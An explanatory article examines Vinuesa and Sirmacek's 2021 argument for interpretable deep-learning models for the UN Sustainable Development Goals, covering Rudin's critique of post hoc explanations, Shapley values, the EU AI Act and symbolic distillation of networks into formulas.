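# Vinuesa and Sirmacek on interpretable deep learning for the Sustainable Development Goals

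## What did Vinuesa and Sirmacek argue, and what did it add to the 2020 paper?

*Interpretable deep-learning models to help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals* is a short opinion piece by Ricardo Vinuesa and Beril Sirmacek, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2021. Vinuesa and Sirmacek argue that people who use artificial intelligence (AI) to pursue the United Nations' development goals should use models whose workings a person can follow. They also argue that researchers who already have a model nobody can follow should extract readable formulas from it.

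Vinuesa is a fluid dynamicist who worked at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm when the piece came out. He has been an associate professor at the University of Michigan since 2025, according to Vinuesa Lab's page *Ricardo Vinuesa*. Sirmacek works on computer vision and was then at Saxion University of Applied Sciences in the Netherlands. AIhub's profile *Beril Sirmacek* still lists her there.

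This account of the argument follows a preprint that Vinuesa and Sirmacek posted in August 2021. The later journal version fills a single page and may differ in detail. The core recommendation seems unchanged, since KTH's notice of the same title (2021) summarizes the published version as a call for inherently interpretable models, or for frameworks that add interpretability.

### Goals, networks and black boxes

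The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals that the UN's member states adopted in 2015 as part of their 2030 Agenda. They include ending poverty (SDG 1), climate action (SDG 13) and strong institutions (SDG 16). The goals have 169 more specific targets. Target 1.1, for instance, is to end extreme poverty.

Deep learning is a form of machine learning, in which a program learns a relationship from examples instead of having a programmer specify it. Huntingford, Jeffers and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence to aid climate change research and preparedness*, describe a deep neural network as a graph. Data enter at the bottom, pass through hidden layers of nodes called neurons, and leave at the top as output. Every connection has a weight that controls how strongly one neuron affects the next, and every neuron has an offset that sets its sensitivity.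 Training adjusts the weights and offsets over many examples until the errors are small enough.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a deep network for images. It slides small filters across the pixels and learns during training which patterns each filter should respond to. A filter in an early layer may respond to an edge, and one in a later layer to something like a road, even though nobody programmed the network to detect roads.

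Researchers call a model a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. This can happen because the owner keeps the model secret, or because the model is too complex to follow even when every weight is visible. Deep networks have the second problem even when their owners share them. Scientific American explains that these networks develop their own rules, so researchers often cannot say how or why they arrive at a given result. An interpretable model has a form that lets a person see how it reaches its output, such as a formula with three terms or a short decision tree.

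### The 2020 paper

Vinuesa had already led a much larger study, *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), which looked for published evidence of AI helping or hindering each of the goals' 169 targets. Its ten authors, including the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the physicist Max Tegmark, served as the experts in a procedure called consensus-based expert elicitation. For each goal, one or more of them searched the literature, another author who had not taken part in that analysis criticised the result, and they discussed it until they agreed. They accepted published studies of real applications or laboratory trials, reports from bodies such as the UN, and documented commercial products, but excluded conjecture and media coverage. A single published study was enough to establish a link between AI and a target,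 although nearly all targets had several.

They also defined AI broadly, as any software that can do at least one of several things, such as perceiving, predicting, deciding or conversing, so the results cover far more than deep learning.

On this count, AI could help with 134 targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%). These add up to more than the total of 169 targets, so some targets are in both groups. Target 1.1 is in both because AI can help locate poverty from satellite images, but may raise the qualifications that jobs require and so deepen inequality.

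The authors then weighted the links by type of evidence. A study with sophisticated methods and results that might generalise counted as 1, a data-based study of narrower reach as 0.75, an anecdotal or qualitative one as 0.5, and a theoretical or speculative one as 0.25. For each target, they used only the highest weight for benefit and the highest for harm. The weighting lowered the share of targets that AI could help to 71% and the share it could hinder to 23%. The case for harm thus rested on weaker kinds of evidence than the case for benefit. The difference was especially large for SDG 1, where the weighting cut the share of targets at risk by 43 percentage points.

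The authors do not read this as good news about AI. They note that researchers and companies have an interest in publishing successes, that some harms may only show up in longer studies, and that much of the favourable work was done in laboratories, on limited datasets or with prototypes. Because one study was enough to make a link, the figures are best taken as a summary of what people had published, not a measure of how large any effect is.

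The paper often discusses transparency, mostly as something institutions owe to people. Some authorities score citizens to control their behaviour, and the authors say that among the worst problems with this is that citizens are not told what data go into their scores or what the consequences may be. They call for legislation on the transparency and accountability of AI. They recommend that each application for the SDGs come with a statement of its guiding ethical principles and how they align with existing guidelines. They also want openness about the choices behind the design, development and use of all applications, including where the training data came from and who governs those data.

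A developer could meet every one of these requests with documents, and Vinuesa and colleagues never ask that a model itself be readable. They mention interpretability in one sentence, where they write that its absence "adds an additional complication to the enforcement of such regulatory actions". That is a difficulty for regulators, who have to apply rules to a system that is hard to inspect. They come closer to the later argument when they ask for research into why AI systems fail, as a step towards accountability. They also recommend building existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics, into models, but they do so to save energy, because a network that starts with some knowledge needs less training.

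### The argument of 2021

Vinuesa and Sirmacek start from the same premise as the 2020 paper, that AI can both help and hinder progress toward the SDGs. They argue, with examples, that lack of interpretability is one of the main limitations of current AI in this respect.

One example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments introduced phone apps that warned people who had been near an infected person. Vinuesa and Sirmacek argue that people should have a right to contest the algorithm's decisions, and that interpretability would be essential to that right. The example goes back to *A socio-technical framework for digital contact tracing*, in which Vinuesa, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) proposed 19 criteria for such apps and tried them on three, from Austria, the United Kingdom and Singapore. None of the three met the criterion that users can contest decisions or demand human intervention.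 A separate criterion covered explaining the app's output and making the app auditable.

None of the criteria in the 2020 paper required an interpretable model. Vinuesa and Sirmacek added that requirement in 2021, basing it on the right of appeal. Contact-tracing apps are a slightly odd example to support it. Their basic rule (you were near someone while that person was contagious) is not hard to understand, and a user who wants to challenge a warning first needs someone to hear the challenge.

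The climate example, for SDG 13, is more important to the argument. Vinuesa and Sirmacek write that black boxes make it hard to find the source of an error and to tell how much each factor matters, and that governments and the public may be unwilling to accept advice from such models. They attribute these points to Huntingford and colleagues, whose paper does not support them. Huntingford and colleagues use "black boxes" to describe Earth system models, which are physics-based simulations of the climate, and propose machine learning as a way to understand those simulations better. They do not discuss whether governments or the public would accept a model's advice. The closest evidence in their paper is a trial of storm forecasting in which professional forecasters preferred the AI-based forecast to human intuition in 75% of cases, which if anything suggests that users will accept AI.

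The piece's other climate source fits somewhat better. In *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Weather and Climate Modelling*, Chantry, Christensen and colleagues warn that a single black-box scheme would struggle to project the future climate, but their concern is extrapolation. A climate projection covers conditions that nobody has yet observed, and a model that has learned only from past data has little basis for predicting them. They propose using schemes that incorporate the laws of physics, though such schemes might or might not be easy for a person to understand.

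Others in the field share the worry about opacity, so it does not depend on these citations. Carbon Brief's *How artificial intelligence is fast becoming a key tool for climate science* describes machine learning as hard to draw insight from and often very difficult to validate in physical terms. It is less clear whether opacity leads institutions to reject AI systems. By July 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was running its first AI forecasting system every day alongside its older tools, according to FERS's *Data driven climate modelling*. The system forecasts weather rather than climate, and the older tools remain as a check, but its use shows a public institution adopting AI for forecasts that matter. Vinuesa and Sirmacek's own example of a refusal is medical. They say the deep-learning version of Streams, a kidney-disease app from the AI company DeepMind, failed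 to win approval.

Having set out the problem, Vinuesa and Sirmacek turn to what people might do about it. A common answer is post hoc explanation, in which a separate method gives an account of the black box after training while the black box goes on making the predictions. The authors do not think this is enough. They side with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that models should be interpretable in themselves. (Vinuesa has since found more use for explanation. The University of Michigan's page *Ricardo Vinuesa* describes research on turbulence and aerospace that uses SHAP, a tool of the general kind that the 2021 piece criticises.)

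Vinuesa and Sirmacek say that a model should ideally be interpretable from the start. But many deep networks have already been trained on large databases, and making them interpretable without losing accuracy may be difficult or impossible. For these networks, they recommend a method by Miles Cranmer and colleagues, which fits algebraic formulas to the parts of a trained network and replaces those parts with the formulas.

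Their main example is a 2016 study in which Neal Jean and colleagues used a CNN to estimate poverty from satellite images. Vinuesa and Sirmacek argue that a formula would show how much each factor, such as light at night or roofing material, contributes to the estimate. Specialists would then know how to improve the model, and policymakers could design better measures against poverty. They say face recognition, lending, recruitment and health would also benefit. They end by arguing that interpretable models would stand a chance of being used in practice because they would fit the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI.

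### From disclosure to the form of the model

In 2021, Vinuesa and Sirmacek added a demand that the model itself be interpretable. The requests in the 2020 paper all concern information about a system. A development agency can meet them by publishing its data sources, design decisions and ethical principles, and may still be running a CNN that nobody in the agency can follow. Disclosure addresses secrecy, but Vinuesa and Sirmacek are mainly concerned with complexity, which remains after the agency has published everything.

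The 2020 paper presented interpretability as a way to make regulators' work easier. In 2021, Vinuesa and Sirmacek argued that it is essential for developing efficient strategies against poverty, so aid planners need it too.

The shift is clearest in satellite mapping, because both papers cite the same study by Jean and colleagues. The 2020 paper lists the mapping as a benefit for target 1.1 and includes no reservation about the maps. The drawback it gives for that target, higher job qualifications, is unrelated to them. A year and a half later, Vinuesa and Sirmacek still count the maps as a benefit, but only if someone makes the model interpretable.

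This argument rests on a stronger claim about how ethics and results relate than the 2020 paper made. That paper treated the two separately and allowed that an application might improve SDG outcomes without fully following ethical guidelines. Vinuesa and Sirmacek expect the interpretability that makes a model trustworthy to make it more effective as well. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim. One could test it by checking whether officials with a readable formula direct aid better than officials with an accurate map they cannot explain. Vinuesa and Sirmacek call their piece a Comment, and it reports no experiments. They do not convert any poverty network into a formula, and they present the formula in their diagram as a very simple example.

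Vinuesa and Sirmacek's later argument does not address most of the 2020 paper's other concerns, including the energy that computing consumes, AI tools that only large producers can afford, and research that neglects the problems of poorer countries. Even a fully interpretable network could leave these problems unchanged.

Vinuesa soon made a milder case for interpretability. In *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals*, published at the end of the same November, Goh and Vinuesa (2021) cite Vinuesa and Sirmacek for the claim that interpretability can make AI easier to implement and audit. They mainly propose regulating concrete applications rather than AI technology in general, and they do not require interpretability.

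## Is explaining a black box enough, or must the model itself be interpretable?

Vinuesa and Sirmacek do not define interpretability or the "mere explanations" they contrast it with. They base the distinction on Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019.

Rudin uses "explanation" for a second model meant to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour in a readable form. For example, a bank might use a black box to predict who will default on a loan. Its predictions might roughly match a simple rule that people behind on their current credit are more likely to default. The rule describes the black box's predictions, which may differ from what borrowers do.

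An interpretable model needs no second model to explain it, because its builders have restricted its form. They may limit it to a few terms, or require its output to rise whenever a certain input rises. Rudin gives no general definition of interpretability, because what people can follow depends on the field, and she treats it as a matter of degree. For tabular data, she favours sparse models, which have few terms, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

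This looseness is a problem for anyone who wants to require interpretability. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) reviews research on finding equations in data, the tradition behind the method Vinuesa and Sirmacek recommend. Researchers in this field often treat interpretability as essential to discovery but hesitate to define it, and in practice often equate it with sparsity (having few terms in an equation). But a short formula doesn't help a reader who does not know what its variables stand for.

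The recommended method also does not fit neatly into Rudin's distinction between explaining a black box and using an interpretable model. Formulas fitted to a trained network are at first a second model of the kind she warns about. They become an interpretable model only when they replace the network, and they must then be judged by their own accuracy.

### Rudin's case against explanations

An explanation that matched the black box on every input could make the predictions itself, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation of a model still in use must therefore differ from it somewhere. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time and so is wrong 10% of the time. A user who cannot tell which cases are wrong cannot trust the explanation or the model behind it.

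That conclusion is too strong for some uses. A researcher looking for rough patterns can tolerate an error in every ten cases. Rudin is mainly concerned with finding faults in models and with high-stakes decisions such as parole, where that error rate is unacceptable because a prisoner's release can depend on one prediction.

An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions almost perfectly and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not. Rudin argues that ProPublica could not learn how COMPAS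 works from this method, and she does not claim to know herself.

A common way to explain a prediction about an image is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affected the output. Some methods hide each part in turn and record how the prediction changes, while others calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky that look essentially the same, although one gives the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps show which pixels mattered, but not how the network used them. Someone who saw only the husky map might well take it as a sign that the network had recognised a dog for good reasons.

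The same gap would matter in poverty mapping. If a saliency map highlighted a village's roofs, an official would still not know whether the network had counted them as a sign of wealth or of poverty.

People often accept black boxes because they expect a readable model to be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for structured data, where the inputs are already meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules learned from data, using only age, sex and past offences, does about as well on records from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin's team tried several algorithms and found that their performance differed by at most 1%. Using readable models helped more than changing the algorithm, because it made errors in the data easier to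 find.

She also has a general reason to expect such results. Many different models usually fit a limited data set about equally well, and the larger and more varied that group is, the more likely it is to include a readable one.

However, COMPAS is a weak stand-in for a deep network. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests the model would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the comparison mostly shows that a secret model is not necessarily better than a public one. The grid project is more relevant, as are studies she cites in which standard machine learning was no better than interpretable methods at predicting rearrest. All of this evidence comes from structured data.

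Rudin concedes that interpretable models are harder to build for images. Deep learning has brought large gains there, and a short formula over pixels would make no sense. She instead proposes adding a layer of prototypes to the network. These are typical parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network compares parts of a new photograph with its prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a label, so the explanation is part of the calculation. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from, though harder to train. They are not fully transparent, because the network also learns its own measure of similarity and a person may not see why it rates two heads as alike.

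Her proposed rule allows for such difficulties, because it bars black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well. An agency could keep using a poverty-mapping CNN until someone built an interpretable model that matched its performance. Vinuesa and Sirmacek set no such condition.

### What a Shapley value leaves out

Vinuesa and Sirmacek extend the criticism of saliency maps to Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. In machine learning, the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the prediction across all possible orders of adding the features.

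Suppose a model predicts daily consumption per person in a village from two features, roofing and distance to a town. In this invented example, the model predicts $2 given neither feature, $3 given only roofing, $4 given only distance, and $7 given both.

| Order | Roofing adds | Distance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Roofing first | 1 (from 2 to 3) | 4 (from 3 to 7) |
| Distance first | 3 (from 4 to 7) | 2 (from 2 to 4) |
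| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 3 |

The general formula, which Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa (2024) set out in their review *Additive-feature-attribution methods*, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here N is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this share is one half for each S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the prediction when the features in S are already present.

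The table shows that distance mattered more than roofing for this village. The two values add up to $5, so they account for the full difference between $2 and $7. Rudin's 90% argument does not apply here because the values are exact for this prediction and are not meant to imitate the model elsewhere.

The Shapley values don't fully describe the model. Its actual rule is 2 + r + 2d + 2rd, where r and d are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. The last term adds $2 when both are present. A different model, 2 + 2r + 3d, has no such bonus, yet it also predicts $7 for this village and gives the same Shapley values. For a village with only the roofing, the first model predicts $3 and the second $4. Someone with only the Shapley values could not detect this difference, which is obvious from the formulas.

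More detailed scores can recover some of what is missing. Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa describe interaction values, which in this example would separate the $2 bonus from the effect of each feature by itself. But 20 features form 190 pairs and many larger combinations. An exact calculation also needs a prediction for every possible set of features, more than a million for 20 features, so programs that deal with images have to approximate. And because most networks cannot run with an input missing, the analyst has to put in a reference value that stands for "no information", and a different choice can change the scores.

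Even with the full formula, an aid agency would not know whether new roofs make a village richer, because richer villages may simply buy better roofs. Shapley values and formulas both describe the model, so finding out what would reduce poverty takes other evidence.

### Vinuesa's later use of Shapley values

Vinuesa has since co-written a series of papers that rely on SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. The 2024 review introduces these methods with the premise, which Rudin shares, that the best explanation of a model is the model itself. Newton's law F = ma, for example, needs no further explanation. But its authors think a deep network is too large to serve as its own explanation, so they accept a simplified one.

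Most of this work is about turbulence. In *Identifying regions of importance in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning* (2023), Cremades, Hoyas and colleagues trained a CNN to predict how a simulated flow between two walls would look a moment later, with an error of about 2%. They used SHAP to score how much each intense structure in the flow contributed to the prediction. Ejections, in which slow fluid moves away from a wall, received 75% of the total score, and sweeps, in which fast fluid moves towards it, received 22%. The top-scoring structures were not always the ones that contributed most to the flow's shear stress, an established measure of their importance. In a follow-up, *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence* (2024), Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa used the scores to define a new set of structures, which only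 partly matched those physicists already knew.

Physicists use the scores here to decide where to look. They can check a suggestion against the equations of fluid motion or a new simulation, and a wrong suggestion doesn't lead to anyone being refused a loan. Rudin herself accepts black boxes as a step in discovering knowledge. Up to this point, Vinuesa's purpose differs from his purpose in 2021, so he need not have changed his mind.

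Vinuesa and his colleagues have also checked whether the SHAP scores pick out anything physical. In *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence*, Reverte-Badillo, Cremades and colleagues (2026) compared the scores with surprisal, which measures how improbable a change in velocity is, given the velocity just before. They calculated surprisal from the simulations, without the network. Near the walls and outside the known structures, SHAP was about 11 times as likely to select high-surprisal points as low-surprisal points in one flow, and about 5 times as likely in another, at similar energy and distance from the wall. Inside the known structures, the factor was only about 1.3. Surprisal also seemed unusually high at the boundaries between fast and slow fluid within the selected regions, but the difference was no longer clear among boundaries of similar energy.

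This is decent evidence that the scores can find physically interesting regions. It does not answer the husky objection, because it does not show what the network computes from those regions. The authors also caution that the scores do not establish causes.

*Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) also reports a practical use. Researchers trained a controller to act on the flow structures that SHAP had linked to drag, and this worked better than training it to reduce drag directly.

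The same article looks beyond turbulence. It proposes using explanations to certify AI systems, and its list of high-stakes uses includes healthcare and finance. It argues that an opaque model can yield explanations good enough for certification, depending on the risk and the use. In 2021, Vinuesa and Sirmacek had named health and lending among the areas that needed interpretability, and had dismissed Shapley-based methods as mere explanations. On certification, Vinuesa has since moved away from that position.

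He still has some of the earlier worry. The 2026 article warns that explanations produced after the fact can create a false sense of understanding. It lists tests of whether they are faithful and stable among the research still needed, so certification by explanation remains a proposal.

### The Streams example

Vinuesa and Sirmacek give only one example of opacity keeping a model out of use, the kidney app Streams. They write that the deep-learning version failed because it could not show how it reached its decisions, and that the app was later approved with a simple but less accurate decision tree. Their source is a blog post by DeepMind's Dominic King, which the journal version also cites.

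King's *Why doesn't Streams use AI?* (2017) gives a different account. Streams used a formula that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) already applied to blood tests to detect acute kidney injury, not AI. DeepMind made an initial ethics application in 2015 for research into a better algorithm, but did not go ahead with the research. Clinicians at the Royal Free Hospital in London said their main difficulty was acting on alerts in time, in a health service that still used pagers and shared computers, and DeepMind's team was too small to build the app and do the research at once. King writes that DeepMind had done no AI development with the hospital by the time he wrote, and he mentions neither a refusal nor a decision tree.

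Other accounts are consistent with King's. Royal Free London's *NHS and technology leaders agree groundbreaking partnership* reports that the first version was registered with the UK medicines regulator before its launch in early 2017. DeepMind later built an AI that predicts kidney injury, but it did so with the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Suleyman and King (2019) present that AI as something for the future in *Using AI to give doctors a 48-hour head start on life-threatening illness*.

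There is no sign that a regulator preferred the NHS formula to a deep network because people could understand the formula. Vinuesa and Sirmacek may have had it in mind as the simple, less accurate model, since King says it gives false alarms for patients with chronic kidney disease and ignores age. Without Streams, the 2021 piece has no documented case of an opaque model being refused, and King's post suggests that a hospital's phones and computers can matter more than the algorithm.

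### What EU rules require

Interpretable models could fit the EU's 2019 guidelines, as Vinuesa and Sirmacek hope, but so could some black boxes. A passage of the guidelines reproduced by Ethics Guides says that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases it suggests other measures, including traceability, auditability and openness about what the system can do. How much explanation is needed depends on the context and on how serious an error would be. Another passage, quoted by the research project PANELFIT, says that people should be able to understand and trace an AI system's decisions, but allows for trade-offs involving explainability.

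The guidelines were voluntary, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets legal requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information to help users interpret the output. Article 14, on human oversight, refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which suggests that a black box with a suitable explanation tool could comply.

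Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems has the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This comes close to the right of appeal that Vinuesa and Sirmacek wanted for contact-tracing apps, but it does not require an interpretable model. Rudin had complained that earlier EU data-protection law left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model, and the phrase "clear and meaningful" does not make this clear either.

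Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These dates cover Article 13. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement concerns most of the duties in the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it is less clear whether the new dates apply to it. But the right it gives depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the rules for deciding that are in Chapter III.

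Some of Vinuesa and Sirmacek's examples fall within the Act, since National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and credit assessment among the high-risk uses. Their main example, a map of average consumption by village, probably does not, because it involves no decision about any individual. Neither article is likely to apply unless a public authority in the EU uses the map to decide who qualifies for help.

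## How does the recommended method turn a network into a formula?

Vinuesa and Sirmacek take their method from physics. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) used it to recover the laws behind simulated particles. The method relies on symbolic regression, a search for a short algebraic formula that fits a set of data. Symbolic regression finds both the shape of the formula and its constants, whereas in ordinary regression an analyst chooses the shape, such as a straight line, and the computer finds only the constants.

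The usual tool is a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random formulas built from constants, input variables and operations such as addition and division. It keeps those that combine a good fit with simplicity, alters them at random or swaps pieces between them, and repeats this many times. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of inputs and operations, so problems with many inputs become too large to search.

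Cranmer and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a neural network to split the problem into small parts, then searching for a formula for each part. Researchers call this method symbolic distillation.

### The four steps

The method begins with designing a network whose structure suits the data. A model's structure contains assumptions, called its inductive bias, that shape how it generalises beyond its training data. For particles that push and pull on one another, Cranmer and colleagues chose a graph neural network (GNN), which represents the data as objects and links between them. The GNN's message function computes a list of numbers, called a message, from two linked objects. The GNN adds up the messages arriving at each object, and its node function uses the total to make a prediction for that object.

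Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. A force acts between each pair of particles, the forces on a particle add up, and dividing the total by the particle's mass gives its acceleration. The GNN learns only to predict accelerations and is not given the forces.

The next step is to train the network. A message in these experiments could contain 100 numbers, and without a constraint the network may spread information across all of them in a way that is hard to read. Cranmer and colleagues therefore added an L1 penalty to the training error. This penalty grew with the size of the numbers in the messages, which pushed most of them towards zero. In other runs they allowed only two or three numbers per message, to match the dimensions of the simulated space.

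They also give a mathematical reason why such messages should correspond to forces. If mass is ignored and the GNN predicts perfectly for any number of particles, the node function must turn a single neighbour's message into the force from that neighbour, and the sum of several neighbours' messages into the sum of their forces. The node function must therefore be linear in the messages. If each message also has the same number of components as the force, the node function can be inverted, so each message must be a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotated or stretched copy.

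In the third step, the researchers run the trained network on a sample of data, record each part's inputs and outputs, and search for a formula that fits them. Finally, they replace the parts with the formulas and refit the constants to the original data, because the small errors in the separate formulas would otherwise build up. Vinuesa and Sirmacek leave this refit out of their summary.

Splitting the network makes the search far smaller. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, a search for the complete formula has to consider every pair, or 10¹⁸ combinations. The trained network supplies the inputs and outputs of each part, so the program can search for the two formulas separately, with only two billion candidates in total. When Cranmer and colleagues ran their search program on the raw particle data without a GNN, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly.

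### Choosing among the candidates

The search produces a list of formulas, with the best one found at each level of complexity. Complexity is roughly the number of constants, variables and operations in a formula. Longer formulas usually fit better, so picking the lowest error would nearly always mean picking the longest. Cranmer and colleagues instead chose the formula with the highest score on

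score = (log of previous error − log of this error) / (this complexity − previous complexity)

where "previous" means the next simpler formula on the list. In this invented example, the program is looking for a formula in one variable, x.

| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 8.0 | – |
| ax | 3 | 6.0 | 0.14 |
| ax² | 5 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| ax² + bx | 9 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

The rule selects ax², which cuts the error by three quarters for two extra units of complexity. The last formula is slightly more accurate but adds four more units. This preference for brevity suits physics, where many laws are short. In a field without such laws, the rule may give up accuracy that a user would want to keep.

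### Forces and dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues first tried the method on simulations whose force laws they knew. In one, springs connected the particles. For a spring with a resting length of 1, any fixed mix of the horizontal and vertical force has the form

(aΔx + bΔy)(1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and r is the straight-line distance. The method recovered

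0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

This is the same law, apart from a tiny constant and a small difference between 1.36 and 1.37.

Cranmer and colleagues' main comparison covered four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. With messages limited to the right size, the method recovered the law in all eight cases. With the L1 penalty it recovered six, failing on electrically charged particles in both two and three dimensions. Another kind of penalty succeeded in four cases. Cranmer and colleagues also report some failed formulas, including one for a three-dimensional spring force that uses only two of the three components of the particles' separation and omits the straight-line distance r. They make no general claim about when the method will work.

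The dark-matter test was harder because nobody knew the right formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to estimate how much denser than average the surroundings of each halo were. The data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. After training with the L1 penalty, the GNN used only one of the 100 numbers in its messages, and the search produced this formula:

δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), with e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

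Here δ is the excess density, M is the halo's own mass, and Mⱼ and dⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour. The new formula's average error was 0.0882, against 0.121 for a hand-made formula that adds up the mass within a fixed radius. The new formula has seven fitted constants, four more than the hand-made one, so some of the gain may come from extra flexibility. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why heavy and nearby neighbours count for more, but they left the formula's other features for later study, so even experts may not immediately understand a formula they can read.

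In a separate test, the researchers held out the densest 20% of halos and repeated the procedure on the rest. The search found a formula of the same form.

| | Error on training halos | Error on held-out halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

Vinuesa and Sirmacek call this result very encouraging because the formula generalised better than the network. They do not mention that its error on the training data was 28% higher than the network's. The formula was the better choice for halos unlike any in the training data, but the network would probably have been better for halos similar to those it had already seen.

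### Networks that people have already trained

Vinuesa and Sirmacek recommend the method for existing networks because rebuilding them would be costly. But the first two steps in their summary are to design a suitable network and train it, so an agency with a finished CNN would still have to pay to build a new one.

The particle experiments suggest that those two steps matter a lot. Cranmer and colleagues also trained GNNs with 100-number messages and no penalty, which is closer to how people ordinarily train networks. These predicted the particles' motion about as well as the penalised ones in most cases, but none of the eight gave the correct force law. A trained network can therefore be accurate without having any part that corresponds to a simple formula. Even these GNNs had a structure suited to the problem. Cranmer and colleagues note that CNNs have less explicit internal structure,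 which leaves less to interpret part by part.

Cranmer has kept to this approach in later work. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (Alford, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes building a new architecture "primed for interpretability" and contrasts this method with "post hoc analysis of existing networks".

The best case for Vinuesa and Sirmacek's proposal comes from newer software. In February 2026, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer released *SymTorch*, a tool that can fit formulas to a part of any network written in PyTorch, a common deep learning library. It records the inputs and outputs of the chosen part, runs the genetic search and can put the resulting formula into the network. The rest of the network can then continue training to make up for errors the formula introduces.

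Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiments in two dimensions, fitting formulas to two message components for each of four force laws, eight in all. GNNs trained without a penalty did better than before, giving the right form for four of the eight components, though some of these formulas captured only part of the force. A new technique that gradually removes message components during training gave the right form for all eight, with minor flaws in two. The method can therefore still work after ordinary training, but is much less likely to.

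Tan and colleagues' closest test to the case Vinuesa and Sirmacek had in mind used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that its developers had not designed for distillation. They replaced a block of calculations with formulas in some of its 28 layers. Each block takes in 1,536 numbers, far too many for symbolic regression, so they first compressed these into 32 statistical combinations. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing one well-chosen block raised perplexity from 10.8 to 11.2, and replacing seven raised it to 17.2. Most of the loss came from the compression rather than the formulas, except in one early layer, where compression alone raised perplexity by about 5 but adding the formulas raised it by nearly 2,000.

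Replacing seven blocks made the model 19% faster, which was the aim, but not much easier to understand, because the variables in the formulas are mixtures of unnamed internal numbers.

Tan and colleagues say that the search for a formula becomes harder with every added input, and that compressing the inputs is not enough if one relationship is spread across several parts of the network. They recommend designing the network so that each part has to learn a distinct function, which again means planning for distillation before training.

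### Replacing the network or describing it

A distilled formula is an interpretable model in Rudin's sense only if it replaces the network, as in Cranmer and colleagues' final step. Several recent studies keep the network and use the formula as a post hoc explanation. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) approximates the output of a particle-physics classifier with a formula made of known physical quantities. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) does something similar for a network that combines the outputs of several language models. Because the search for a formula is random and can return different results, the researchers ran it 50 times and checked which components kept appearing. An official given the result of a single run would not know whether another run would have explained the same network differently.

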